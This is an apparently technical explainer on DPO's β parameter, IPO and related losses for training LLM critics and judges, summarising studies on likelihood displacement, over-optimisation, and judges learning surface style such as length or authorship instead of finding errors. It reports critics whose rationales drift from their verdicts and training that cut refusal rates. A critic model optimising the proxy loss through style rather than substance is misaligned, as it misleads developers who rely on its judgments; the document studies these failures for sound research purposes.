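*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one text always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite gap between their rewards. An infinite gap divided by any finite β is still infinite, so the ideal model never writes the losing text. For the correction and the praise, the probability of the correction would go to 1 whether β was 0.1, 1 or 100.

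The loss, −log σ(β*m*), approaches zero as the margin *m* grows, without ever reaching it. β therefore affects how fast the margin grows but does not limit its size.

A preference may look certain only because there is little data. If 80% of raters would prefer one critique, a single rater's choice will still make the preference look certain, whichever critique they choose, and three raters will all choose the better one 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

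The argument applies when the critic can fit each pair perfectly. But a critic uses the same parameters for every pair, and different pairs can push those parameters in opposite directions. For example, a critic might be unable to tell ten pairs apart, nine of which favour the critique that finds an error and one of which favours the polite critique. Their average loss is lowest when σ(β*m*) is 0.9, so at β = 0.1 the margin *m* settles at 22. Here β does control the final result, because the labels disagree. The danger is greatest when a large model can memorise each pair separately, because only the end of training then stops the margin from growing.

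To fix this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the DPO loss with one they call Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). It gives every margin a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, 1/(2β), with β written as τ in the IPO paper. The target is 1 at β = 0.5, 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01. If the margin passes the target, the loss rises and training pulls the margin back. RCO's squared-error loss also sets finite targets, but they depend on each critique's utility.

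In IPO, β determines how far the critic moves from the reference even when the label is certain. If the reference probabilities are 0.2 for the correction and 0.8 for the alternative, and the label favours the correction, IPO raises the correction's probability to 0.29 at β = 1, 0.40 at β = 0.5 and 0.97 at β = 0.1.

The supporting experiments are very small. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a model to choose among three options, with no text involved, and gave it one comparison for each pair. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the option that won both its comparisons, at every β they tried. IPO stayed closer to the reference when β was large. These results confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about language models, and they left tests on language models to later work.

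*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model gives the dispreferred text a higher log-probability than the preferred text, by more than the IPO target margin, a model with zero IPO loss still gives the dispreferred text the higher log-probability. In the earlier worked example, the reference log-probabilities are −80 for the useful critique and −60 for the praise, so the praise is ahead by 20. The IPO target at β = 0.1 is 5, so the praise would still be ahead by 15 in a critic with zero loss. Only a β below 0.025 would reverse the order.

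IPO also controls only the difference between two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this does not keep either text's probability close to its reference value. Both critiques can become much less likely even when the margin equals its target, so IPO doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

### A sweep on a judge

Few published studies compare several values of β on a judge. Wang and colleagues did so with the 8B version of SFR-Judge, after its main training. They wanted to specialise the judge in contextual evaluation, which means assessing answers that must be based on a supplied document, such as summaries or answers to questions about retrieved passages.

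They took answers from RAGTruth, a dataset that marks whether answers are faithful to their source, and paired each factual answer with a non-factual one for the same question and document, counting the factual answer as better. They then built 12,500 preference pairs from a teacher model's right and wrong judgments, as in the main training. Four-fifths of these pairs contained critiques with verdicts, and the rest only verdicts.

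They trained for three epochs (passes through the data) at each of five values of β: 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For each value they reported the best checkpoint, or version saved during training. They tested on ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 choices between two answers, and also measured average accuracy on the seven general benchmarks from their main study.

As β fell, the judge became more accurate on contextual evaluation and slowly lost general accuracy. The smallest value, 0.01, gave the best contextual result, 55.6%, and Wang and colleagues call the drop in general performance minimal. OpenAI's o1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 55.3%, but a difference of 0.3 points on 2,000 choices could easily be due to chance. After the same specialist training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model SFR-Judge was built from, scored at most 45.2%, also at β = 0.01.

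As the ideal model predicts, a smaller β changed the judge more. The judge did better on the new task and slightly worse on the old ones. The ten-point gap between the two starting models is a separate finding, which Wang and colleagues attribute to SFR-Judge's broad earlier training. This is plausible, but that training had already included RAGTruth as a classification task, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the same source.

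The sweep does not show that 0.01 is the right β for judges in general, because 0.01 was the smallest value tested and an even smaller one might have done better. Choosing the best checkpoint also hides any decline later in training, which is the main risk with a small β. If checkpoints were chosen by their benchmark scores, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high.

The SFT term, which trains the model to imitate correct judgments, may also have affected the result. Its weight in SFR-Judge's original loss does not depend on β, so if the sweep kept that loss, lowering β also increased the relative weight of imitation. For an 80-token critique with a 720-token input, the DPO term starts with 280 times the weight of the SFT term at β = 0.7, and 4 times its weight at β = 0.01. Part of the improvement could then come from this imitation.

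The sweep also measured only verdicts, and a small β might improve those without improving critiques. One possible reason is the verdict-only pairs. At β = 0.7, such a pair's weight in training falls to a fifth of its initial value once the odds on the right verdict have risen 23-fold, for instance from a probability of 60% to 97%. At β = 0.01, the pair keeps nearly all its weight well past that point, so training continues to strengthen the verdict directly. Con-J's verdicts improved during training while its rationales became less consistent with them, so the critiques need to be checked separately at each β.

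### Sweeps on other tasks

Researchers have compared values of β more often for models that write answers than for critics, and the best values vary widely. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a generative judge scores a model's new answers during training, and DPO trains the model on those scores. Of five β values from 0.002 to 0.1, the smallest produced the answers that a separate, more trusted evaluator rated highest. Smaller values generally did better, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

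*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) found nearly the reverse with pairs that a model had labelled by judging its own answers. At β = 0.1, the trained model solved only 5.06% of problems on its first attempt. The best configuration, at β = 5, solved 13.56%, which was still worse than SFT. According to the paper, the labels were probably too noisy. At β = 5, a pair's preference probability reaches 90% at a margin of only 0.44, so the best DPO run may have been the one that learned least from bad labels.

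Other sweeps show a trade-off or hardly any effect:

- *Antislop* (2025) used DPO to stop a 12-billion-parameter model from writing 1,000 overused words and phrases. At β = 1, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but the model avoided only 74.7% of the banned expressions. Smaller values, down to 0.01, clearly damaged the writing.
- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident false answers to 22,267 questions. The rate rose from 7.16% at β = 0.2 to 7.32% at 0.1 and 7.64% at 0.05. With a modified loss that caps the margin directly, the rate hardly depended on β.
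- *TrueBrief* (2026) trained a small model to write faithful summaries, with β between 0.2 and 0.7. Faithfulness scores ranged only from 0.634 to 0.651, with the best at 0.5.

None of these models was a critic, and the tests had little in common, so the numbers don't transfer to critics. The two extreme cases are still worth comparing, because a small β lets the labels change the model a lot, which helps only if the labels are reliable. When a judge is trained on verdicts with known answers, the verdict labels are fairly reliable. Labels based on a rater's opinion of two critiques are much noisier, which would be a reason to start with a larger β for them, though nobody seems to have tested this on critics.

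A large β only partly protects against bad labels, because it also increases the extra weight that DPO gives to pairs the critic ranks against their labels. At β = 0.01, a mislabelled pair with a margin of −10 has 1.1 times the weight of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 10. This ratio rises to 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.5.

### Adapting β to the pairs

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines how the best β depends on the two texts in a pair. It starts with pairs of chat-assistant replies from which people chose the one they preferred, and calls these low-gap pairs because both replies are usually reasonable. To make high-gap pairs, it replaces the dispreferred reply with one from a weak 2.8-billion-parameter model.

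With low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a small model's win rate from about 42% to 33%, where a win means that GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to the dataset's chosen reply. With high-gap pairs, a larger β helped. Wu and colleagues explain that low-gap pairs are more informative and so justify larger updates, whereas a model can overfit to the obvious differences in high-gap pairs.

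Their method adjusts β for every batch, the group of pairs that the model processes in one training step:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

β₀ is the starting value, typically 0.1. *M̄* is the batch's average implicit-reward gap, which for each pair is β₀ times the margin, and *M*₀ is a running average of the same quantity over earlier batches. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose *M*₀ is 1 and α is 0.5. A batch with an average gap of 2 gets a β of 0.15, and a batch with an average gap of 0 gets 0.05.

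The method also filters each batch, drawing 80% of the pairs at random but favouring those whose reward gap is close to the average. A very large gap suggests the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a very negative one may indicate a wrong label.

With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 51.5% under standard DPO to 55.2% with the adjustable β and 57.1% when filtering was added. On a different test with larger models, Llama-3-8B's win rate rose from 37.4% to 38.2%, while Mistral-7B's fell from 21.6% to 20.4%. Both models' length-corrected win rates rose by two to three points.

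Giving each pair its own β worked worse than setting β for each batch or using standard DPO, although it seems more precise. When 40% of the data were high-gap pairs, the win rate was 16.8% with pair-level β, 34.9% with batch-level β and 29.2% with standard DPO. Wu and colleagues found that pair-level adjustment spread the reward gaps more widely and made outliers more influential.

These experiments used dialogue and summaries, so they are only indirect evidence about critics. IF-CRITIC's matched pairs, which differ in one segment, are an extreme case of low-gap data and might suit a small β. Pairs in which a strong model wrote one critique and a weak model the other are closer to the high-gap data. But the reward gap measures only how far the critic has already separated two critiques, not whether it did so by learning to find errors or by learning to recognise the stronger model's style.

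Developers can weight the pairs instead of adjusting β. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains judges to choose between two computer programs, and uses a small set of newer and harder problems to learn a weight for each older training example. In the paper's analysis, an example's weight rises if training on it would improve the judge on the newer problems, and the size of the change depends on how far the judge is from having learned the example. For DPO, that factor is 1 − σ(β*m*). With a very small β, it stays near one half for nearly every pair, so it no longer separates easy pairs from hard ones.

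Qin and colleagues raised the accuracy of their DPO judge from 81.7% to 83.2% by weighting by type of problem, a gain of two problems on a test of 131. They also report gains or ties with other training losses, which makes the method more credible than this result alone would.

### The usual value and the length of a critique

Many developers simply set β to 0.1. Yu and colleagues chose this value for RCO, Fu and Xue used it in their iterative training, and *TrustJudge* lists it among its DPO settings. *Learning from Saturated Data* traces this standard value to Rafailov and colleagues, whose experiments covered sentiment, summaries and dialogue, but not critiques.

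A β value taken from another task may be much stricter or looser than it was there, because the margin adds up changes over all the tokens. At β = 0.1, the modelled probability that the better critique is preferred reaches 90% at a margin of 22. If both critiques have 400 tokens, an average change of about 3% in each token's probability is enough, provided every change favours the better critique. With 70 tokens each, the average change has to be about 17%.

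## When the loss falls but the critic gets worse

A falling DPO loss means the margins on the training pairs are growing, but this does not guarantee better critiques. Preferred critiques can become less likely along with the dispreferred ones. Quality can peak and then decline as the critic moves away from the reference model. Training on pairs that contain text the critic would never write can also damage the critic. Most of the direct evidence for these failures comes from general assistants, and the results on critics are fewer and less direct.

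### Both critiques become less likely

In the worked example, training could also reach the margin of 10 by lowering the log-probability of the useful critique from −80 to −84 and that of the praise from −60 to −74. The useful critique would then be about 55 times less likely than before training, and the praise would be 1.2 million times less likely. The loss would still be 0.313, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability.

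Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. Several teams had already noticed it, including Pal and colleagues earlier that year, who suspected pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits. It still turns up in recent work. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) logs both log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, during training on 100 pairs of assistant replies:

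| Pass through the data | Preferred | Dispreferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A thousand passes over 100 pairs is an extreme case. But *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found a sharp fall on test pairs, so the effect is not limited to pairs the model has memorised.

The cause is that both critiques depend on the same parameters. Let *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, *w* the pair's weight βσ(−β*m*), and λ the weight of any SFT term. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the preferred critique's log-probability by about

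$$\Delta\log\pi(c^+|x) \approx \eta\big[(w+\lambda)\,\|g^+\|^2 - w\; g^+\!\cdot g^-\big]$$

The first term comes from raising the probability of the preferred critique, and the second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the other one. The product *g*⁺·*g*⁻ is large when the same parameter changes affect the probabilities of both critiques. Without an SFT term, the preferred critique becomes less likely whenever *g*⁺·*g*⁻ exceeds ‖*g*⁺‖².

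Razin and colleagues derived a score for each pair that has the same form:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = h^+\!\cdot h^- - \|h^+\|^2$$

Here *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are each the sum, over one text's tokens, of the internal vectors the model uses to predict the next token. The researchers ranked the pairs in a large dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred texts fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. The number of edits separating the two texts, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a factor, did not predict the fall.

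That last result matters for critics. IF-CRITIC's matched pairs share most of their wording, yet they produced a better judge than ordinary pairs did. Shared wording is therefore a poor reason to discard a pair. (The IF-CRITIC result concerns verdicts, so it doesn't tell us whether the preferred critiques became less likely.)

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so other texts must gain what these two lose. These two exact wordings lose a negligible amount, since even the praise started at about one in 10²⁶. The danger is that the same update also changes the probability of every similar critique.

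Razin and colleagues showed this with one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt at a time. Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

A simplified calculation shows how the loss can fall while the critic gets worse. Suppose the model places words on a line by how affirmative they are, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it by the difference between their positions, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards "Yes". If "Yes", "No" and "Never" start with probabilities of 5%, 85% and 10%, a step that gives a margin of 2 changes them to 76%, 24% and less than 1%. The loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer.

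The same thing happened with longer texts. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They had the models write pairs of replies to such requests and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so another model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

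A critic could fail in the same way if both critiques in a pair identify the subtraction error and differ only in how well they explain it. Training would lower the probability of a critique that identifies the error, and critiques that praise the layout might become more likely. This prediction is based on results from other tasks, not on critics. It applies most to pairs labelled by opinion, because pairs labelled by verdict always contain one right verdict and one wrong one.

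Lost probability can also go to whatever the model was already most likely to write. When training pushes one token down, the score of every other token, before conversion to a probability, rises in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes the last one down with a step size of 1. The scores change by +0.9, +0.09 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The middle token loses about half its probability even though training didn't push it down directly.

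Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this "squeezing" in Pythia-410M, a small model they trained on people's choices between assistant replies. The log-probability of preferred replies fell by 11.9 and that of dispreferred replies by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. In a critic, the most likely output may be a critique that would fit almost any answer.

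### Telling a harmful fall from a harmless one

Developers can detect displacement by logging the two log-probabilities separately, on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. A fall in the preferred one isn't proof of harm, though. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain why. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred texts first, so those texts resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio over a reference model's own samples is

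$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This quantity starts at zero and becomes negative after any change, good or bad. In the experiments, quality improved at first as the preferred texts became less likely, and declined only after their likelihood had fallen further.

The argument is weaker for judges such as Con-J, whose training pairs come from sorting a model's own samples by verdict. The average log-probability of all the samples has to fall, but the right judgments can still become more likely if the wrong ones become sufficiently less likely.

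*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another harmless case. In its analysis, a training step raises a text's probability if the text wins its comparisons more often than the model predicts, and otherwise lowers it. A critique that wins 80% of its comparisons will therefore become less likely if the model's implicit reward gives it a 90% chance of winning, because the step corrects that overestimate.

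A developer can tell the cases apart by tracking the likelihood of two more critiques of each held-out answer, one that describes the same error in different words and one that misses it. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the reworded critique becomes more likely, and catastrophic if the critique that misses the error becomes more likely instead.

### How far an SFT term helps

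An SFT term raises the probability of the preferred critique regardless of the margin. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) shows that adding this term amounts to minimising the DPO loss while keeping the average log-probability of preferred texts above a floor. Developers set the floor only indirectly, through the term's weight λ, and a small λ may give a floor too low to matter.

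The formula for a single step gives a rough idea of the λ required. If *g*⁺·*g*⁻ is 1.5 times ‖*g*⁺‖², the preferred critique becomes more likely only if λ exceeds *w*/2. With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.025 at the start of training. SFR-Judge's λ of 0.00125, from the earlier example, is a twentieth of that, and would stop the preferred critique's probability from falling only once the margin reached about 37. Con-J's λ of 10⁻⁶ is 25,000 times smaller than the starting threshold.

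Other judges were trained with more weight on the SFT term. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained RISE-Judge with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.2. They call this a small weight, but if their code follows the printed formula, the SFT term starts with four times the weight of the DPO term. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained with an SFT weight of 1. That weight is very strong if the loss uses the log-probability of the whole critique, but about as weak as SFR-Judge's if the loss divides that log-probability by length, as SFR-Judge's does.

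*Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that an SFT term weighted heavily enough to fully correct the falling probabilities also dominates training. The formula gives the same result, because once *g*⁺·*g*⁻ is more than twice ‖*g*⁺‖², λ has to be larger than *w*, which makes the training mostly imitation.

In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate further. The evidence for filtering is therefore stronger than the evidence for the SFT term, at least for refusals, and computing the scores takes only one pass through the data and no training.

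Mouiche and Bahi compared several changes to the training method, again on the small Pythia model. Cal-DPO adds a fixed target for the implicit rewards, and DPO-Shift weakens the push against dispreferred texts for all pairs. Their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens that push only for dispreferred texts that are already very unlikely. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model.

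| Method | Margin | Preferred replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extra SFT stage, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The methods with the largest margins damaged unrelated replies the most. Adding an SFT stage before DPO did not help the preferred replies, so a better starting point does not remove the need to change the loss.

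However, Gate-DPO would not have helped in the soldiers example. The version in the table reduces the push only when the geometric mean of a text's token probabilities approaches 10%. At a log-probability of −74 over 60 tokens, the praise still has a mean of 29%, so the gate has no effect and the loss is the same as in standard DPO.

### Quality that peaks and then declines

Over-optimisation is a different failure, in which the measure being optimised keeps improving after real quality has begun to fall. In RLHF this happens because the language model learns to produce text that the reward model scores too highly. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern there.

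They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces the DPO loss with a hinge loss that reaches zero at a fixed margin. They ran each method at seven values of β for one pass through the data, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When β constrained them only loosely, the 6.9B models usually performed best after only 25% of the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

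The win rates fitted a curve that earlier researchers had found for RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

This curve peaks where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. Because *a* and *b* depend on the model and data, a developer needs to measure a new critic's quality at several distances before using the formula to find its peak.

Neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs with a positive margin predicted the win rate, partly because the loss depends only on the texts in the pairs. Suppose two raters disagree about whether the useful critique or the praise is better, so the data contain the pair once in each direction. The loss is lowest when both critiques have the same log-ratio. If the reference model gives them equal probability, a critic that writes each half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that writes each 0.5% of the time and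 writes text no rater has seen the other 99%. The KL penalty in RLHF would strongly discourage such a change, but DPO does not compute that penalty.

There is less evidence on critics. Yu and colleagues tried up to 40,000 DPO pairs when training RISE-Judge. The score on RewardBench, a benchmark of choices between two answers, showed no obvious change between 20,000 and 40,000 pairs, which suggests a plateau rather than a decline. The final judge scored 92.7%, compared with 87.7% after SFT alone. They added the SFT term partly to prevent over-optimisation, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

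RewardBench, too, measures only verdicts. Con-J's rationales became less consistent with its verdicts while the verdicts improved, so a judge can stay accurate while part of its critique gets worse. This is the closest thing to over-optimisation that a study of a critic has directly measured, although training on labels that covered only verdicts could also explain it.

The practical response is to save several checkpoints during the first pass and choose the one that writes the best new critiques. For code or maths, a developer can keep a set of answers with known errors and count how many errors each checkpoint finds and how many it invents. The developer can also estimate each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference by averaging the log-ratios of the critiques it writes for those answers. The summarisation experiments support both stopping at the best checkpoint and tightening the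 constraint, and IPO has some support as well.

### Critiques the model would not write itself

People and stronger models often write critiques to which the model in training assigns a very low probability. A common measure of how unlikely a text is to a model is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The 80-token useful critique has a log-probability of −80, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. If an expert wrote the same correction in 80 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, the total would be −240 and the perplexity about 20.

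Unlikely tokens also produce larger updates. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, so it is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05. When an expert wrote the critique, much of the update may come from the expert's unusual phrasing instead of the corrected subtraction.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, met this problem while training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model to refuse unsafe requests. They first used refusals written by people as the preferred responses. These had high perplexity, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. They then used a system prompt to make the model write its own refusals, and report that both problems went away. They give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.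 Con-J's hints work similarly, since they get the model to write the preferred judgment itself.

This seems to conflict with the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which a model's own samples caused the damage and replies from other models did not. The results probably differ because Razin and colleagues' self-generated pairs mostly contrasted one refusal with another, whereas Li and colleagues paired a refusal with the model's ordinary reply. Together, the two results support using pairs in which both replies sound like the model but differ in substance.

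Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more dramatic example in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on records of an agent answering questions with search tools. They shortened the records in six ways and ran DPO with each shortened record preferred to its original. In the crudest method, a language model deleted rounds it considered redundant, sometimes removing the source of a fact that later rounds relied on.

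DPO on these crude pairs diverged when it started from a model fine-tuned on the original records, and the team reports that outputs overflowed the context window. An SFT term with a weight of 0.5 did not prevent the divergence. Training on the other five sets did not diverge. When the team first fine-tuned the model on the crudely shortened records, DPO on the same pairs was stable and raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 45.9%, still below the 48.4% of the model trained on the original records.

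Experiments on critics suggest the same pattern, with milder effects. IF-CRITIC did worse when the corrected segments came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of the critic itself. Woodrow and colleagues' feedback model, however, improved on pairs that mostly compared an assistant's own words with a model's. They had already fine-tuned it on assistants' comments from earlier terms, which should have made such wording much more probable under the model. RISE-Judge similarly used SFT on GPT-4o's judgments before DPO on pairs sampled from the resulting model.

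Developers can check for this problem before training by computing the perplexity of both critiques in each pair under the reference model. If the preferred critiques have much higher perplexity than the model's own critiques, developers can have the model write replacements or fine-tune it on similar critiques before DPO.

### Pairs that are close in quality

Many datasets contain pairs in which one text is only slightly better than the other. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs of assistant replies by the difference between the ratings a language model had given them. They ran DPO on three groups of 5,000 pairs, and groups with smaller rating differences produced worse assistants.

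They then tried MixDPO, which runs DPO on the clearer pairs, followed by SFT on the preferred replies from the 7,387 closest pairs. The table compares it with standard DPO on Llama-3-8B. The first two columns are win rates in per cent, the first corrected for length, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.37 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

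The result is mixed, because MixDPO did worse on Arena-Hard. It is also sensitive to the cut-off, the rating difference below which a pair counts as close. When Pang and colleagues doubled the cut-off, the AlpacaEval score fell to 6.48, lower than with DPO alone.

Close ratings can mean that the two texts are similar, that the label is unreliable, or both, and this experiment doesn't separate these explanations. IF-CRITIC's matched pairs are similar in wording but their labels are mostly certain, and they helped. That suggests unreliable labels cause more of the harm than similarity does, which would put pairs chosen by a rater's overall opinion most at risk. A developer can label each pair again, using a second rater or the same model with the critiques in the opposite order, and then compare critics trained with and without the pairs whose labels disagree.

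## Learning the style of good critiques instead of their substance

Even with correct labels, if the better critiques in the training pairs tend to be longer, the critic can lower its loss by writing long critiques instead of accurate ones. Length, layout, tone and confidence are all part of surface style, and can change without affecting whether a text is correct.

A critic may learn the favoured style and write three tidy paragraphs about the soldiers' answer, yet still miss that 2,000 minus 1,050 is 950. A judge may also favour answers written in a certain style and pick the answer of 700 metres because it is padded or in bullet points. These problems can occur separately, since a judge that writes very short critiques can still prefer long answers.

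### How style lowers the loss

Suppose the preferred critique is longer in 80% of pairs, and a rule sees nothing but length. The best it can do is give the longer critique an 80% chance of being preferred. Its average loss is then

$$-0.8\log 0.8 - 0.2\log 0.2 = 0.500$$

which is well below the starting value of 0.693, although the rule has not read a word of either critique. The more lopsided the pairs, the more the rule gains:

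| Pairs in which the preferred critique is longer | Lowest loss from length alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 80% | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.325 |

A critic that also learned to find errors would reach an even lower loss, but training can initially favour length more strongly. Suppose that in 30% of the pairs only one critique finds the error, and that critique is always preferred. In the rest, both find it or both miss it. All pairs have the same weight at the start of training, so the initial push towards a feature depends on the share of pairs that favour it minus the share that oppose it. That is 0.3 for finding errors and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for length, since the longer critique is preferred in 80% of pairs. Any critic can also write more, but it may be unable to do the arithmetic needed to find errors. Even after the critic has learned to find errors, length helps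 it predict the label in the other 70% of pairs.

A critic can learn a style, such as writing longer critiques, with little change in the loss. Suppose a critic stops after each sentence with probability 1/4, so that its critiques average four sentences. If training lowers the probability to 1/8, the average doubles to eight. For a pair of critiques with six and two sentences, this raises the log-probability of the longer one relative to the shorter by only 4 × log((7/8)/(3/4)), or 0.62. If every pair has those lengths, the longer critique is preferred in 80% of pairs and β is 0.1, the average loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.675.

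A judge's verdicts can come to depend on style in a slightly different way. Both judgments in a pair respond to the same two answers, so the answers' lengths can affect the margin only through the content of the judgments. But if the better answer is longer in 80% of the training data, choosing the longer answer is right 80% of the time, and the calculation is the same as before. In the soldiers' problem, the answer of 475 metres shows one more step of working than the answer of 700 metres, so a judge could choose it for that reason alone and be right.

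When the label is an opinion about which critique is better, style can also influence the label. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. That judge is old and was rating answers, not critiques, but many developers use the same kind of model to choose the better critique.

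Some trained critics seem to have picked up a style, such as DPCO's thorough but vague critiques and the positive tone of Woodrow and colleagues' feedback model. Neither case isolates the effect of DPO on style. To measure that effect, a developer could have the critic review the same held-out answers before and after DPO, then check whether its critiques changed in length or tone and whether they identified more real errors. Longer critiques that identify no more errors would suggest that the critic had only learned to write at greater length.

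### When a stronger model writes every preferred critique

If a strong model writes every preferred critique and a weak model writes every dispreferred one, authorship predicts the label in every pair, whereas length does so in only some. The critic could then bring the loss as close to zero as training allows by learning to favour the strong model's vocabulary or its tendency to open with a summary, without learning to check the answer under review.

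Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, build pairs this way to make judges less biased. They train judges with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters in three stages: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that rewards the judge when its scores and choices agree with each other. The DPO stage is meant to remove the influence of answer order, length and formatting. In the main text, the preferred judgments ignore these features and the dispreferred ones show a bias. According to the appendix, a stronger teacher wrote the preferred judgments, and the current judge or a weaker one wrote the others.

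The two descriptions are compatible, since the teacher may well be less biased. But the two halves of each pair will also reflect every other difference between the two models' writing. Yang and colleagues themselves list the teacher model's identity among the features a judge should ignore.

They trained versions of the 8B judge, each with one stage left out. The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over the three possible verdicts (A, B and tie).

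| Test set | Without DPO | All three stages |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (human labels) | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| JudgeLM | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| FairJudge-Benchmark-1K | 59.6 | 67.6 |

DPO helped on all three benchmarks, but by far the most on the team's own, which comes from the same data pipeline as the training set. The judge may have learned patterns specific to that pipeline, though the comparison can't prove it.

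None of the paper's tables reports how often verdicts change when the answers change order, length or format. The closest measure is agreement between the judge's scores and its choices, which the reinforcement-learning stage targets. Agreement is 65.5% for the trained judge and 60.6% for its starting model. So the claim that DPO removed the biases is untested. Wang and colleagues' early experiment with SFR-Judge suggests that DPO could instead increase bias, because the judge's verdicts became more sensitive to the order of the answers when the wrong judgments came from a weaker model.

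### A false cue added on purpose

Ye and colleagues tested how judges respond to style by adding a misleading cue to Con-J's training data. They used maths pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, so style should not have affected the verdict. They altered a fraction γ of the training pairs and drew the rest at random from the original data.

The experiment tested two biases. For format bias, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in a more conversational style and the wrong answer in a more formal one. For verbosity bias, GPT-4o rephrased the correct answer without adding information, and the rephrasing was attached to the end of the original. The answer of 475 metres, for example, would explain the same calculation twice.

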